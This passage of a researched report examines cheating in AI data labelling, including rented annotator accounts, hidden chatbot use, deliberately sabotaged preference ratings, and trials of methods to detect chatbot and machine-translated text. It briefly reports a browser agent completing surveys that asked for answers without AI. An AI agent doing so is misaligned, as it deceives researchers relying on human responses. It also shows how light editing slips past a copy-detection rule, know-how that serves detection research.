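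Some projects avoid testing strangers by recruiting through communities. For *INDIC DIALECT* (2026), researchers hired annotators and one expert per dialect from the regions of India where that dialect is spoken. Two annotators independently labelled 5% of the data, and their agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For *Oral to Web* (2026), fieldworkers recorded minority languages of Bangladesh, asked a second speaker from each community to check the recordings, and later showed the finished data to community members, so anyone pretending to speak a language would have had to deceive people from that community.

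Referral over the internet is weaker. In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025), eight of 30 volunteer evaluators came through referrals, and the organisers simply asked everyone to sign up only for their native languages. No study found so far measures how often people vouch for someone who can't do the work. Friends may share a dialect and opinions, or recommend a relative who needs the money. The Bangladeshi data has a median of four speakers per language, so avoiding such ties would often be impossible.

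### Learners who label well

All these checks assume that native speakers produce better labels. Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Annotation* with 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian, from beginner to advanced. The learners judged whether reviews were positive, decided whether one sentence followed from another, marked names in text and answered questions about a passage. Some could use a dictionary, while others saw a machine translation beside the original.

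Native speakers got an average of 8.53 out of ten right. Learners with dictionaries got 7.72 and learners with translations got 7.31, and both groups took over 50% longer. With majority votes, learners did nearly as well as native speakers, making 21.5 errors in 120 questions compared with 19. The translation group's results come closest here to showing how annotators perform when they read a translation instead of the original, although these annotators knew some of the language and were allowed to use translations.

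Yoo and colleagues also trained models on labels like the learners' and found that they performed about as well as models trained on labels like the native speakers'. The team had too few real labels, so it generated 10,000 artificial ones with the learners' error rates. This weakens the evidence, because the artificial mistakes fall at random among the items in each category, whereas real learners make mistakes on particular items, such as passages with culturally specific expressions. Errors of that kind would teach a model something false about those expressions.

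None of the four tasks required annotators to judge which of two answers sounded more natural, probably the skill in which learners are weakest. The buyer could use learners for comparisons that depend on facts and save its few fluent readers for tone and style.

For some languages, requiring native speakers excludes most of the available people. Yoo and colleagues point out that Irish has about 73,000 daily speakers and more than a million learners. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of chatbots' cultural knowledge, used long-term learners for four of its languages and published each annotator's background, including that of a Japanese-language annotator with ten years of study and one year of residence. Such details are more useful to a reader than the word "native", which would also cover the Tamazight speakers who doubted their own reading.

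A better entrance test would probably be a sample of the job. On a video call, a candidate could choose the better answer in pairs like the two phone-credit answers and explain each choice aloud in Wolof. A good learner could pass, and a native speaker who couldn't read Wolof would fail. The buyer would need one trusted Wolof speaker to write the pairs and listen. A candidate who passed could still use a chatbot to do the real work afterwards.

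## What investigations and leaked documents show about labelling companies

An annotator who passes a language test can still hand the work to someone else or to a chatbot. Labelling companies rarely publish what they know about either practice, so most of the public evidence comes from journalists who posed as workers, obtained internal documents or interviewed contractors. Their reports mainly concern Outlier, its parent company Scale AI, and contractors who work on OpenAI's models. None of these investigations followed a project in a low-resource language.

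### Forty percent of a European wage

Outlier sets pay by country, so an account registered in Canada or Italy can earn far more than one registered in India. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers describe a black market that exploits the difference. Sellers on Facebook and WhatsApp advertise accounts at Outlier, Prolific and similar companies. Some buyers take over an account completely. In other cases, the person who registered the account keeps it, lets a "tasker" abroad do the work, and splits the pay with them.

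Bird and Schepers tested the market under two false names. As "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number, they joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan number, whom they call Felix, wanted someone in Spain to help him set up an Outlier account. He asked for Bartolome's address and phone number and began registering through an internet connection that appeared to come from a Spanish home. Outlier texted Bartolome's phone and asked for photo ID. The reporters then broke off contact, so they never learned whether Outlier would have accepted the application. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work, but the reporters had no other evidence of this.

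The reporters also tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, and after receiving both he demanded $50 more. They never got an account for the $100 they had paid. Some of the people advertising accounts are evidently defrauding buyers, so the number of advertisements is a poor measure of how many accounts are sold.

The reporters then posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account owner, and offered taskers 40% of an account's earnings. They spoke to six people from Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him 50%. Another, Jonathan, sent images of what he said was his work on an Italian account, including dates, project names and the Italian internet address he used. A man in India offered them an Indian account for $25, though few people want Indian accounts because the pay is so low.

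Even a 40% share can attract taskers. On an account that pays $15 an hour, the starting wage a British worker described, the tasker would get $6 and the owner $9 without doing any of the work. Casilli (2026), a sociologist who studies platform work, testified that some workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.34 an hour for training AI. That is the low end and not an Outlier rate, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Honest work had also become harder to find in Kenya after Scale's platform Remotasks, which had employed many people there, left in March 2024.

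For small languages, the incentive depends on where the speakers live. A Wolof account that pays Senegalese rates may be worth little to an outsider, but an Irish or Luxembourgish account would probably pay European rates. If the company buying the labels has nobody who reads Irish, a tasker who knows no Irish could also go undetected for longer than one who knows no English on an English project. The closest case in the AlgorithmWatch report is the Italian account, but Jonathan's speciality was mathematics, and the reporters don't say whether the work required any Italian.

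### What photo ID establishes

Bird and Schepers asked Outlier whether it could be sure the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that "every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work". The company also cited "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and said it promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

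An identity check at sign-up links an account to a real person at one moment. It can stop someone from using an invented name or a crude forgery, but it may not catch a rented account, because the document is genuine and its owner is cooperating. It also doesn't show who reads the answers the following week. A location check can be defeated with a proxy service. Neither check tests language, and a Spanish residence permit doesn't show that its holder can read Spanish, let alone Basque.

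Some people share accounts informally rather than as part of organised crime. Members of one family may take turns on a single account, and some gig workers lend accounts to friends who can't work legally. A relative might be as fluent as the account's owner, but the buyer would be relying on an untested worker.

Repeating the face check during a project makes renting accounts less convenient, and monitoring how people work may reveal that someone else is using an account. Outlier appears to do both. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about the platform in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says that workers had to submit identity documents and face video, and that the complaints describe repeated checks without explanation. The complaints also allege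 that up to 19 trackers follow workers and that keystrokes and mouse movements are recorded every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be converted into a video of a whole work session.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day. The company said it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator had found wrongdoing when that article appeared in early November.

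A buyer of small-language labels would find monitoring appealing because it can be used without knowing the language. A recording might show an annotator copying both Wolof answers out of the task window, or choosing one before anyone could have read them. It would show much less if the annotator used a chatbot on a phone. Comparing answers also takes little typing, so it would be harder than on a writing project to notice that a different person was typing.

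Outlier's controls catch some people. A Kenyan who called himself Mugo told the reporters that he managed a team of taskers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He said he couldn't work out how Outlier had detected them. If his figure is right, a contribution record from before the accounts were blocked could have listed one coordinated team as 40 separate annotators.

### Scale's spam problem on a Google project

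In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Bulba was a code name for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with specialists, but Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

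Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because there weren't enough people to track them down. Some who were caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager at Remotasks who reviewed and approved work said the department assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into their team. The manager also said there were "no background checks whatsoever", even when clients required certain degrees, and that contributors often weren't native English speakers. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) reproduces a passage of Inc.'s story in which a former contributor says Scale "had no authentication at the beginning". Outlier's later statement about mandatory identity checks may mean the company has since tightened its rules.

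Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. He said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Osborne could be right even if contributors submitted a lot of spam. The disagreement is mostly about how much spam got past Scale's reviewers, which neither his statement nor the former workers' recollections settle. Measuring that would require a sample of the data Google received.

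The reviewers could recognise gibberish on sight because they were working in English, but a project manager who can't read Sindhi might not notice that an annotator's written reasons were nonsense.

Scale made crude attempts to stop the spam, with memos and guidelines that called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. On an English project, this punishes honest workers in those countries, but the company can recruit elsewhere. The same rule would make a Sindhi project unworkable, because most Sindhi speakers live in Pakistan. Even the Aya volunteers could find only one active Sindhi contributor. Kenya and Egypt are likewise home to most speakers of several smaller languages.

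Supervisors on the Google programme were also told to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect chatbot writing. The spammers had been submitting so much AI-generated text that the human reviewers couldn't keep up.

### Dismissed for using AI

By contrast, contractors who check other contractors' work on some OpenAI projects are now forbidden to use any AI detector. Their instructions, which Cox (2026) obtained for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, give the reason that these tools "are not reliable". Trials of the detectors are better evidence of their reliability than either company's instructions. The reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and they must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

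Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work finished very quickly. Of these, only the speed would be noticeable when an annotator submits just a preference label.

Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said companies had dismissed people for using AI, and one said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost".

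Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. It said that when it confirms someone has used AI on a task, "we immediately remove them from the project". Mercor didn't say in its statement how many people it has removed or what counts as confirmation.

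On a Wolof project, the rule against AI translation would mean that every reviewer has to read Wolof. If the company has no Wolof reader to spare, a reviewer must either judge annotators only by their working times and other habits or break the rule and risk misjudging them.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they falsified preference choices. They either gave "zero attention to the results" and chose at random, or picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. Checks for chatbot use would not catch this, because it doesn't require a chatbot. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. But in a pool of three who shared the work equally, the same person would supply a third of the labels.

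### Counts without totals

These reports leave little doubt that people rent accounts, submit chatbot text as their own and falsify ratings on commercial projects, but they don't show how often. Briefly's *AI training is booming* summarises a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists flagged them. Some of the accounts for sale were fake, and the groups may share many members, so we can't estimate the number of rented accounts from the number of groups. Outlier alone has more than 900,000 workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Even 10,000 rented accounts would be only about 1% of that total, though they could be a much larger share of the accounts active on a given project.

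The figures from inside the companies have the same limitation. The former manager at Remotasks didn't say how many honest people were in the team that received 800 spammers, and "tons" in a group of thousands could mean 2% or 20%. The sources also have reasons to exaggerate or understate. Account sellers want customers, dismissed workers may resent their employers, and companies want to reassure clients. Reporters are also least likely to hear about the most successful cheats.

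Most of the cases concern English or accounts in high-paying countries, and account rental could be a smaller or larger problem in a small-language pool. Organised sellers need a steady supply of vacancies, so they may not bother with a project that has a dozen openings for Wolof speakers. Managers might also know all twelve annotators by name. But if three of the twelve rented out their accounts, strangers would produce a quarter of the labels, assuming everyone did the same amount of work. The evidence is enough to justify checking such a pool for account rental, but not to estimate how common it is there.

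### Unpaid hours and mistaken bans

Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that data labellers in Kenya often earn just a few dollars a day. They have formed an association that is campaigning for better pay and an end to strict confidentiality agreements. Their complaints help explain why people look for shortcuts, but don't show that the workers complaining took any.

Workers in richer countries can earn much less than the advertised rate once they count unpaid time. A British worker who spoke to AlgorithmWatch spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, which reduces a $15 hourly wage to $11.25 at best. A language worker in Portugal estimated their real rate at about $4 an hour, and a worker in Germany put theirs at $7. In a California lawsuit, a former contractor alleges that Scale promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it.

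Competition for tasks adds to the pressure. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes a study by DiPLab and the technical research collective Reversing.Works, based on 35 interviews with Outlier workers in Europe. Outlier released tasks in batches that several workers could see at once, and the first to click got the work. Outlier did not pay them for waiting. Workers usually had about twenty minutes per task, after which Outlier halved their pay. One former worker, using the name Clara, said she rushed through each task so that others would not take the next one. The interviewees earned an average of about €1,200 a month, roughly 30% below their cost of living.

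These rules penalise annotators who read both answers twice. A buyer who wants careful comparisons could pay annotators for the time they spend, or reserve a fixed number of tasks for each one.

Companies also punish people who have done nothing wrong. Among Scale's documents, Business Insider found lists of suspected cheats and another list of nearly 1,000 people who had been "mistakenly banned". We can't calculate an error rate without the total number of bans, and the list omits any wrongful bans that Scale never recognised.

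Fear of a ban can encourage rule-breaking. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that labellers use private WhatsApp groups to swap advice on getting AI to do the work, and that some keep several accounts in case they lose one. An honest annotator who has seen colleagues suspended without explanation might open a second account as a backup. A fraud check could then flag the duplicate, and the company would have little reason to believe the annotator's account of why it was opened.

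Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, because a worker who knows nothing about an accusation can't answer it. Telling a worker exactly what triggered a suspicion can help a cheat, as the document for OpenAI's reviewers warns. But a company could keep its methods private and still show the annotator ten disputed comparisons, then ask them to explain their choices on a call with another speaker of the language. This would take an afternoon for a pool of three Wolof annotators, though it would be expensive for thousands of English contractors.

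## Experiments that measure and discourage hidden chatbot use

The investigations into labelling companies found many cheats but not what proportion of workers they made up. Researchers can measure a proportion by posting a task themselves and examining every response. Nearly all of these experiments use English writing tasks, where a chatbot leaves text to examine.

### Forty-six summaries

The first estimate came from Amazon Mechanical Turk in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 to condense a medical research abstract of about 2,000 characters into roughly 100 words. The team chose this task because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The instructions didn't mention chatbots. After removing two duplicates, the team had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

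The team then trained a classifier specifically for this task, to estimate the probability that a chatbot wrote a text. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that people had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. For the machine examples, the team gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and collected 320 summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier was right 99% of the time on examples held back from training and 97% on abstracts it had never seen.

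The estimate ranges from 33% to 46% because the team used two cutoffs. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a probability of chatbot use above 50%, and 15 of them (33%) a probability above 98%. This range leaves out sampling error, which is larger. The 95% confidence interval is 20% to 45% for the strict cutoff and 31% to 61% for the loose one.

The task page also recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. The team didn't use these records in its estimate, but used them afterwards to check the classifier at its strict cutoff. Five workers had typed their whole summary, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human-written. The other 41 summaries involved some pasting, which was weak evidence of chatbot use by itself because many workers had pasted sentences from the abstract. The team measured the longest passage that each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries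 this passage was less than 10% of the abstract's length, and the classifier had labelled 10 of those as chatbot-written.

The two signals support each other, but nobody confirmed how any individual worker had written a summary. Five typed summaries are also a weak test of the classifier, because one that wrongly flagged a fifth of honest work would still clear all five about a third of the time.

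### Asking workers to stop, and getting in their way

In a follow-up study, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues moved the task to Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). On 3 July 2023, 168 workers wrote summaries, and three methods of estimating chatbot use gave rates between 33% and 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of those by workers who hadn't.

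Twenty days later, the team randomly divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. Some workers got no special request. Others got an indirect request for the "best human generated responses possible" in their own words. The rest were told directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI and warned that the team would be monitoring. Within each group, the page showed the abstract as ordinary text, showed it as an image, or disabled copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated chatbot use in each version.

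| Request | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct instruction combined with either obstacle cut estimated use by over 40%. About one worker in six still apparently used a chatbot after the team had forbidden it and made copying harder. The indirect request had no significant effect overall. Each version had about 80 people, so small differences between versions mean little.

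Disabling pasting also removes evidence of chatbot use. The team separately counted workers who left near-certain signs of it, either by finishing faster than anyone could read and type or by pasting the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to copied text. The share of such workers fell from 10.9% with no restrictions to zero with a direct instruction and pasting disabled, but workers who can't paste can't leave those blank lines. Only 11 of the 31 workers with near-certain signs admitted using AI when asked afterwards, even though the team promised that honesty would not affect their pay or account.

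Discouraging chatbot use also affected the quality of the summaries. The team marked the words in each abstract that carried essential information about the participants, the treatment and the outcome. Summaries classified as chatbot-written kept 40.1% of these words, compared with 31.2% for those classified as human. Among the summaries classified as human, the direct instruction reduced the share by 6.2%, while the obstacles made no significant difference. Workers who obeyed the instruction may have lost a tool that helped them understand a hard text, or the instruction may have removed some good chatbot summaries that the classifier had mistaken for human ones. Either way, a buyer who checks only quality might reward workers who use chatbots.

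### Later estimates

The 2023 figures in the follow-up sometimes appear with a later date because *Communications of the ACM* published it in 2025. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Without using a classifier, they flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI.

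*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used language models to judge answers from seven surveys, four of them from 2021. The table includes only the three later surveys, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

| Study | Data collected | Platform | Suspected chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first study | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 33–46% |
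| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | July 2023 | Prolific | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | July 2023 to June 2024 | Both | 31% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 84% |

The 2025 gap between platforms is the best supported of these findings, because both groups took the same survey and Xu and Malkin applied the same rules. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so good ratings from earlier clients offered no protection. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

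It's harder to say whether chatbot use on Prolific fell from a third to 8%. Giving an opinion about drones is less work than summarizing a medical paper, and the 8% is only four people out of 50. The rules would also miss someone who photographed the questions and pasted only one or two answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. That includes anyone who did so innocently, for example to translate the instructions.

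The choice of detector can affect the measured rate of chatbot use as much as the workers' behaviour does. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 6% of the answers from 2021, presumably all false alarms because ChatGPT did not yet exist. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the 2021 answers and 54% of those from the later surveys.

The newer evidence on prevention is mixed. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, and their detection rules flagged none of them. This could be chance, because the comparison group had only four suspects. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled pasting for 51 people. Suspected use was much lower, at 27.5% or more, but 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. Another 13.7% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the page's monitoring script.

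Workers can now also hand the whole task to a browser agent, a program that reads and fills in web pages by itself. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Claude's agent completed the survey in 18 of 30 attempts with pasting disabled, but refused all 30 times when the page asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent got stuck when it couldn't paste, and completed 7 of 30 surveys despite the request not to use AI. Gemini's agent refused every survey. A one-sentence request takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including even if many people ignore it.

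### Ratings and comparisons

No study found so far measures hidden chatbot use in preference labels. Wang and colleagues let their annotators search the internet but banned chatbots, and don't report how many broke the ban. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a preference project that allowed annotators to consult leading chatbots under strict guidelines. Whether consulting a chatbot is dishonest therefore depends on the project's rules.

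Annotators who only have to click may not bother to use a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else, even though the leading chatbots got it right. They suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. But comparing answers takes a lot of reading. In Wang and colleagues' multilingual data, the average conversation and its two candidate answers total about 4,400 characters, more than twice the length of the medical abstracts.

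If annotators copy a chatbot's ratings, their errors may all lean the same way, in a direction that depends on the chatbot. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, had 321 people rate the distress in posts from six online communities, such as veterans and mothers. Compared with a community's members, outsiders overstated distress about as often as they understated it. Several language models, including GPT-5, tended to overstate it in the milder posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more conservative.

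### Would annotators in a small language do the same?

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Respondents disagreed about how serious the problem is in underrepresented languages. One thought that for these languages "the problem is still not so huge", while another worried that machine-generated data in them is "easier to submit and harder to detect". Both could be right, since cheating may be rare but go unnoticed when it happens.

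Small-language projects also tend to recruit speakers directly. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, did so for many of those languages. The 84% from Mechanical Turk is therefore a poor guide to annotators recruited through a university or community group.

Some annotators may avoid chatbots because the output is poor. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote badly in low-resource languages. A fluent speaker might be ashamed to submit such text, but someone who had lied about knowing the language wouldn't notice anything wrong. The high marks that Wolof speakers gave Google Translate suggest that this deterrent is also fading as the tools improve.

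Other conditions make annotators more tempted to use a chatbot. The hallucination study needed bilingual annotators because its instructions and reference articles were in English. An annotator who reads English slowly has a good reason to paste the instructions into a chatbot, and asking it for the answer as well takes only a few more words. Wang and colleagues' guidelines also required an explanation of 50 to 250 words for some ratings, without grammar or spelling mistakes. The ban on chatbots makes that requirement much harder to meet for someone who reads Korean perfectly but writes shaky English. Slow typing and unfamiliar keyboards also add to the temptation, much more when the job involves writing than when the annotator only picks A or B. They might affect the Tamazight speakers who never learned the Tifinagh script in this way when they have to write.

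A badly designed entrance test can favour chatbot users. The hallucination study admitted annotators whose labels matched GPT-4's on at least 40% of ten samples. An applicant who asked GPT-4 for the answers would probably pass more easily than an honest one.

### When honest typing looks like copying

Copying and pasting are common even among people who aren't under suspicion. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once, excluding the group that couldn't paste, so their rules flag repeated or matching actions. They accept that the rules would also flag someone who drafts answers in another program, but think this is uncommon because browsers have built-in spellcheckers.

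That reasoning is weaker for a language the browser's spellchecker doesn't cover. A Wolof writer might draft on a phone with a suitable keyboard, or copy the letter ŋ from a web page. An Amharic writer might type in Latin letters on a conversion site and paste the result. Anyone who did this for every answer would break the pasting rule, and disabling paste would stop them from working. Claude's agent entered text without triggering normal keyboard events, and Xu and Malkin suggest treating their absence as a sign of an agent. Some dictation and handwriting tools also insert text without ordinary key presses, so this check can wrongly flag people who use them.

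A manager can avoid much of this by asking annotators before the project starts which typing aids they use, and by recording a short supervised session with each of them for comparison. When annotators give only a preference label and write nothing, the manager can see only their copying. An annotator who copies one word may be looking it up in a dictionary. Copying both answers in full is more suspicious, though it still doesn't show what the annotator did with them.

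### A rate for hundreds and a pool of eight

One person's behaviour changes the rate of chatbot use by 0.6 percentage points in the Prolific sample of 168, but by 12.5 points in a pool of eight. If each of the eight had an independent one-in-three chance of using a chatbot, about 94% of such pools would have between one and five users, or 12.5% to 62.5% of the pool. If the chance were 8%, about half of such pools would have no users.

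Annotators in a small pool often know each other, so their chances of using a chatbot are probably not independent. One who finds a quick method may tell the other seven, or a respected colleague may persuade everyone not to try it. Pools with no chatbot users or many chatbot users would then be more common than calculated here.

Many projects have fewer than eight annotators. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of online comments about gender, used three annotators each for India, Kenya and Nigeria, so the rate of hidden chatbot use in each country could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) assigned one annotator to each language, so the rate could only be 0 or 100%. These rates are also percentages of people, not of labels, and the two can differ greatly when one person produces most of the labels.

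A buyer could use a rate from a large platform to interpret a warning sign, but the result depends on which rate they choose. Suppose a pattern of copying appears in 90% of chatbot users and 10% of honest annotators. If a third of annotators use chatbots, someone who shows the pattern has an 82% chance of being a chatbot user. If only 8% do, the chance is 44%, and the person is more likely to be honest. Published rates run from 8% to 84%, and none come from a small-language pool, so the buyer can't tell which calculation applies. It would be fairer to have the annotator judge a new batch of comparisons under supervision and see whether their choices and speed match their usual record.

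## Trials of methods for detecting machine translation

If an annotator writes a customer's question in French and submits a machine translation as her own Wolof, a buyer can test the text without reading Wolof. Researchers have compared such texts with the output of translation engines, translated them back and forth to see how much they change, and trained classifiers on human and machine translations. These methods work on submitted text, so they could check the prompts, answers and written reasons that some preference projects collect, but they can't show whether an annotator read a translation before choosing A or B.

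### Copies of a known engine

FLORES-101 is a set of 3,001 English sentences that professionals translated into 101 languages so that researchers could test translation software against their work. In *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) report that they barred the translators from using translation engines, because an engine would score unfairly well against translations copied from it. Copying was still the most significant problem that the team's automatic checks found.

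The team measured resemblance with spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, the usual score for comparing two translations of the same text. To calculate BLEU, a program finds what share of the single words in one text also appear in the other, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the first text is shorter than the second. Identical texts score 100. The score depends on how the program divides a text into words, which is a problem in Burmese and Khmer because they don't put spaces between words. For spBLEU, the program therefore cuts every text into short pieces from a single list of 256,000, learned from text in all the FLORES languages.

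Call the submitted translation x, and call the translations of the same English sentence by two engines y₁ and y₂. The team counted x as a copy of the first engine if

spBLEU(x, y₁) > 50 and spBLEU(x, y₁) − spBLEU(x, y₂) > 20

If only one engine covered the language, a score above 50 was enough to count a sentence as a copy. The team set these cutoffs by looking at how scores clustered in tens of languages. When more than 10% of the sentences in a language counted as copies, the translation company had to redo the work.

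The second condition protects honest translators. A sentence such as "The shop is closed today" may have only one natural translation, so a careful translator and both engines will all produce it. Both scores are then 100, the gap is zero, and the rule doesn't flag the sentence. A score of 80 against one engine and 45 against the other is more suspicious, because the translation matches one engine in places where the two engines differ. However, the rule also misses copied translations when the engines agree.

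Small languages often lose this protection because only one engine covers them. Suppose that 12% of an honest translator's sentences score above 50 because they are plain. She would probably fail the 10% limit, and checking more of her sentences would make failure more likely. A false alarm meant extra work for FLORES-101, but an annotator in a preference project could lose her job over one. Retranslating a FLORES-101 language took 35 days on average, and 45 languages needed some retranslation, though that figure includes retranslation for other quality problems.

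Light post-editing can defeat the rule. If an annotator replaces every fifth word of a 20-word machine translation, and each word counts as one piece, the edited text keeps 16 of its 20 single words, 12 of 19 pairs, 8 of 18 triples and 4 of 17 runs of four. Its score is about 48, just under the cutoff. Replacing only the last four words would leave a score of about 78. A cheat can therefore pass by spending a minute scattering a few synonyms through the text, but may fail after carefully rewriting only the ending.

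Chatbots complicate matching because they may word the same translation differently each time, and the annotator can also ask for a casual tone or shorter sentences. A buyer could generate twenty translations and compare the submitted text with the closest one, but honest texts would then also match more often, so the buyer would have to raise the cutoff.

Google used a similar check for *SMOL*, a collection of English texts translated into 115 under-resourced languages. Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) checked for duplicates, odd lengths and similarity to Google Translate, which they had told the translators not to use. These checks flagged very few languages. The translators came from a company that had worked with Google for years, so they may well have followed the instruction. But Google Translate didn't support every SMOL language, and the comparison could easily miss text from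 a chatbot. The team had no general check on fluency because that would have required trusted native speakers outside the company or trusted language models, and neither was available for all the languages.

Both teams also had the English originals, so they could put the same sentences the translators were given through a machine translation engine. A buyer checking a customer's question in Wolof has no original to use this way. If the annotator translated the question from French, only she has seen the French version.

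### There and back again

A back-translation test can check a suspect text without the original. In *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019) based their test on the observation that translation software changes a text less each time the text is translated. They used Google to translate the suspect text into another language and back, then calculated several BLEU scores comparing the result to the suspect text. A classifier trained on known examples used these scores to decide whether the suspect text was human or machine-translated.

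In one example, a person had written in English about choosing "the most suitable legal form". Translating the sentence into French and back changed "suitable" to "appropriate" and "happy" to "pleased", and the result had a single-word score of 0.73 out of 1. Google's English translation of the matching French sentence scored 0.96 after the same process, which changed only "When" to "Once".

The team tested the method on 2,000 English sentences from the European Parliament and 2,000 Google translations of their French versions. Random guessing would be right half the time. With French as the intermediate language, the best classifier was right 75.0% of the time, but with Spanish the classifiers were right only 64% to 66% of the time. The buyer therefore needs to guess which language the annotator started from. French would be a reasonable guess in Senegal, though some annotators might start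 from English.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues say that the method also works in low-resource languages, but their example is Japanese, which has plenty of text and tools. Even in that experiment, the texts they classified were in English and had only passed through Japanese. They used Google both to make the machine translations and to test them, so the results don't show how well the method works if the annotator uses a different engine. For Wolof, the buyer would need an engine that translates well in both directions, because a weak one might garble human and machine text alike and hide the difference between them.

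### Classifiers trained on both kinds of translation

A classifier can also learn to distinguish human from machine translation from examples. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) describes the trial most relevant to small languages, which trained classifiers for English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. English and Spanish each had 60,000 human translations from European Union documents and 60,000 machine translations. Swahili and Afrikaans had only 3,000 training examples each, from FLORES+, a successor to FLORES-101.

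Four freely available models produced all the machine translations for training: three small chatbots, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and NLLB, which is built only for translation. The models translated the same originals as the human translators, so that the classifiers could not succeed just by learning which topics people translate. The team built the classifiers on two existing language models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, and tested them on single sentences and on passages of up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words), usually two to five sentences.

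The table gives the results for mDeBERTa. OpenWHO is a collection of medical texts, and the SMOL texts are more conversational.

| Language and texts | Human sentences wrongly flagged | Machine sentences caught | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU documents | 40% | 72% | 29% | 90% |
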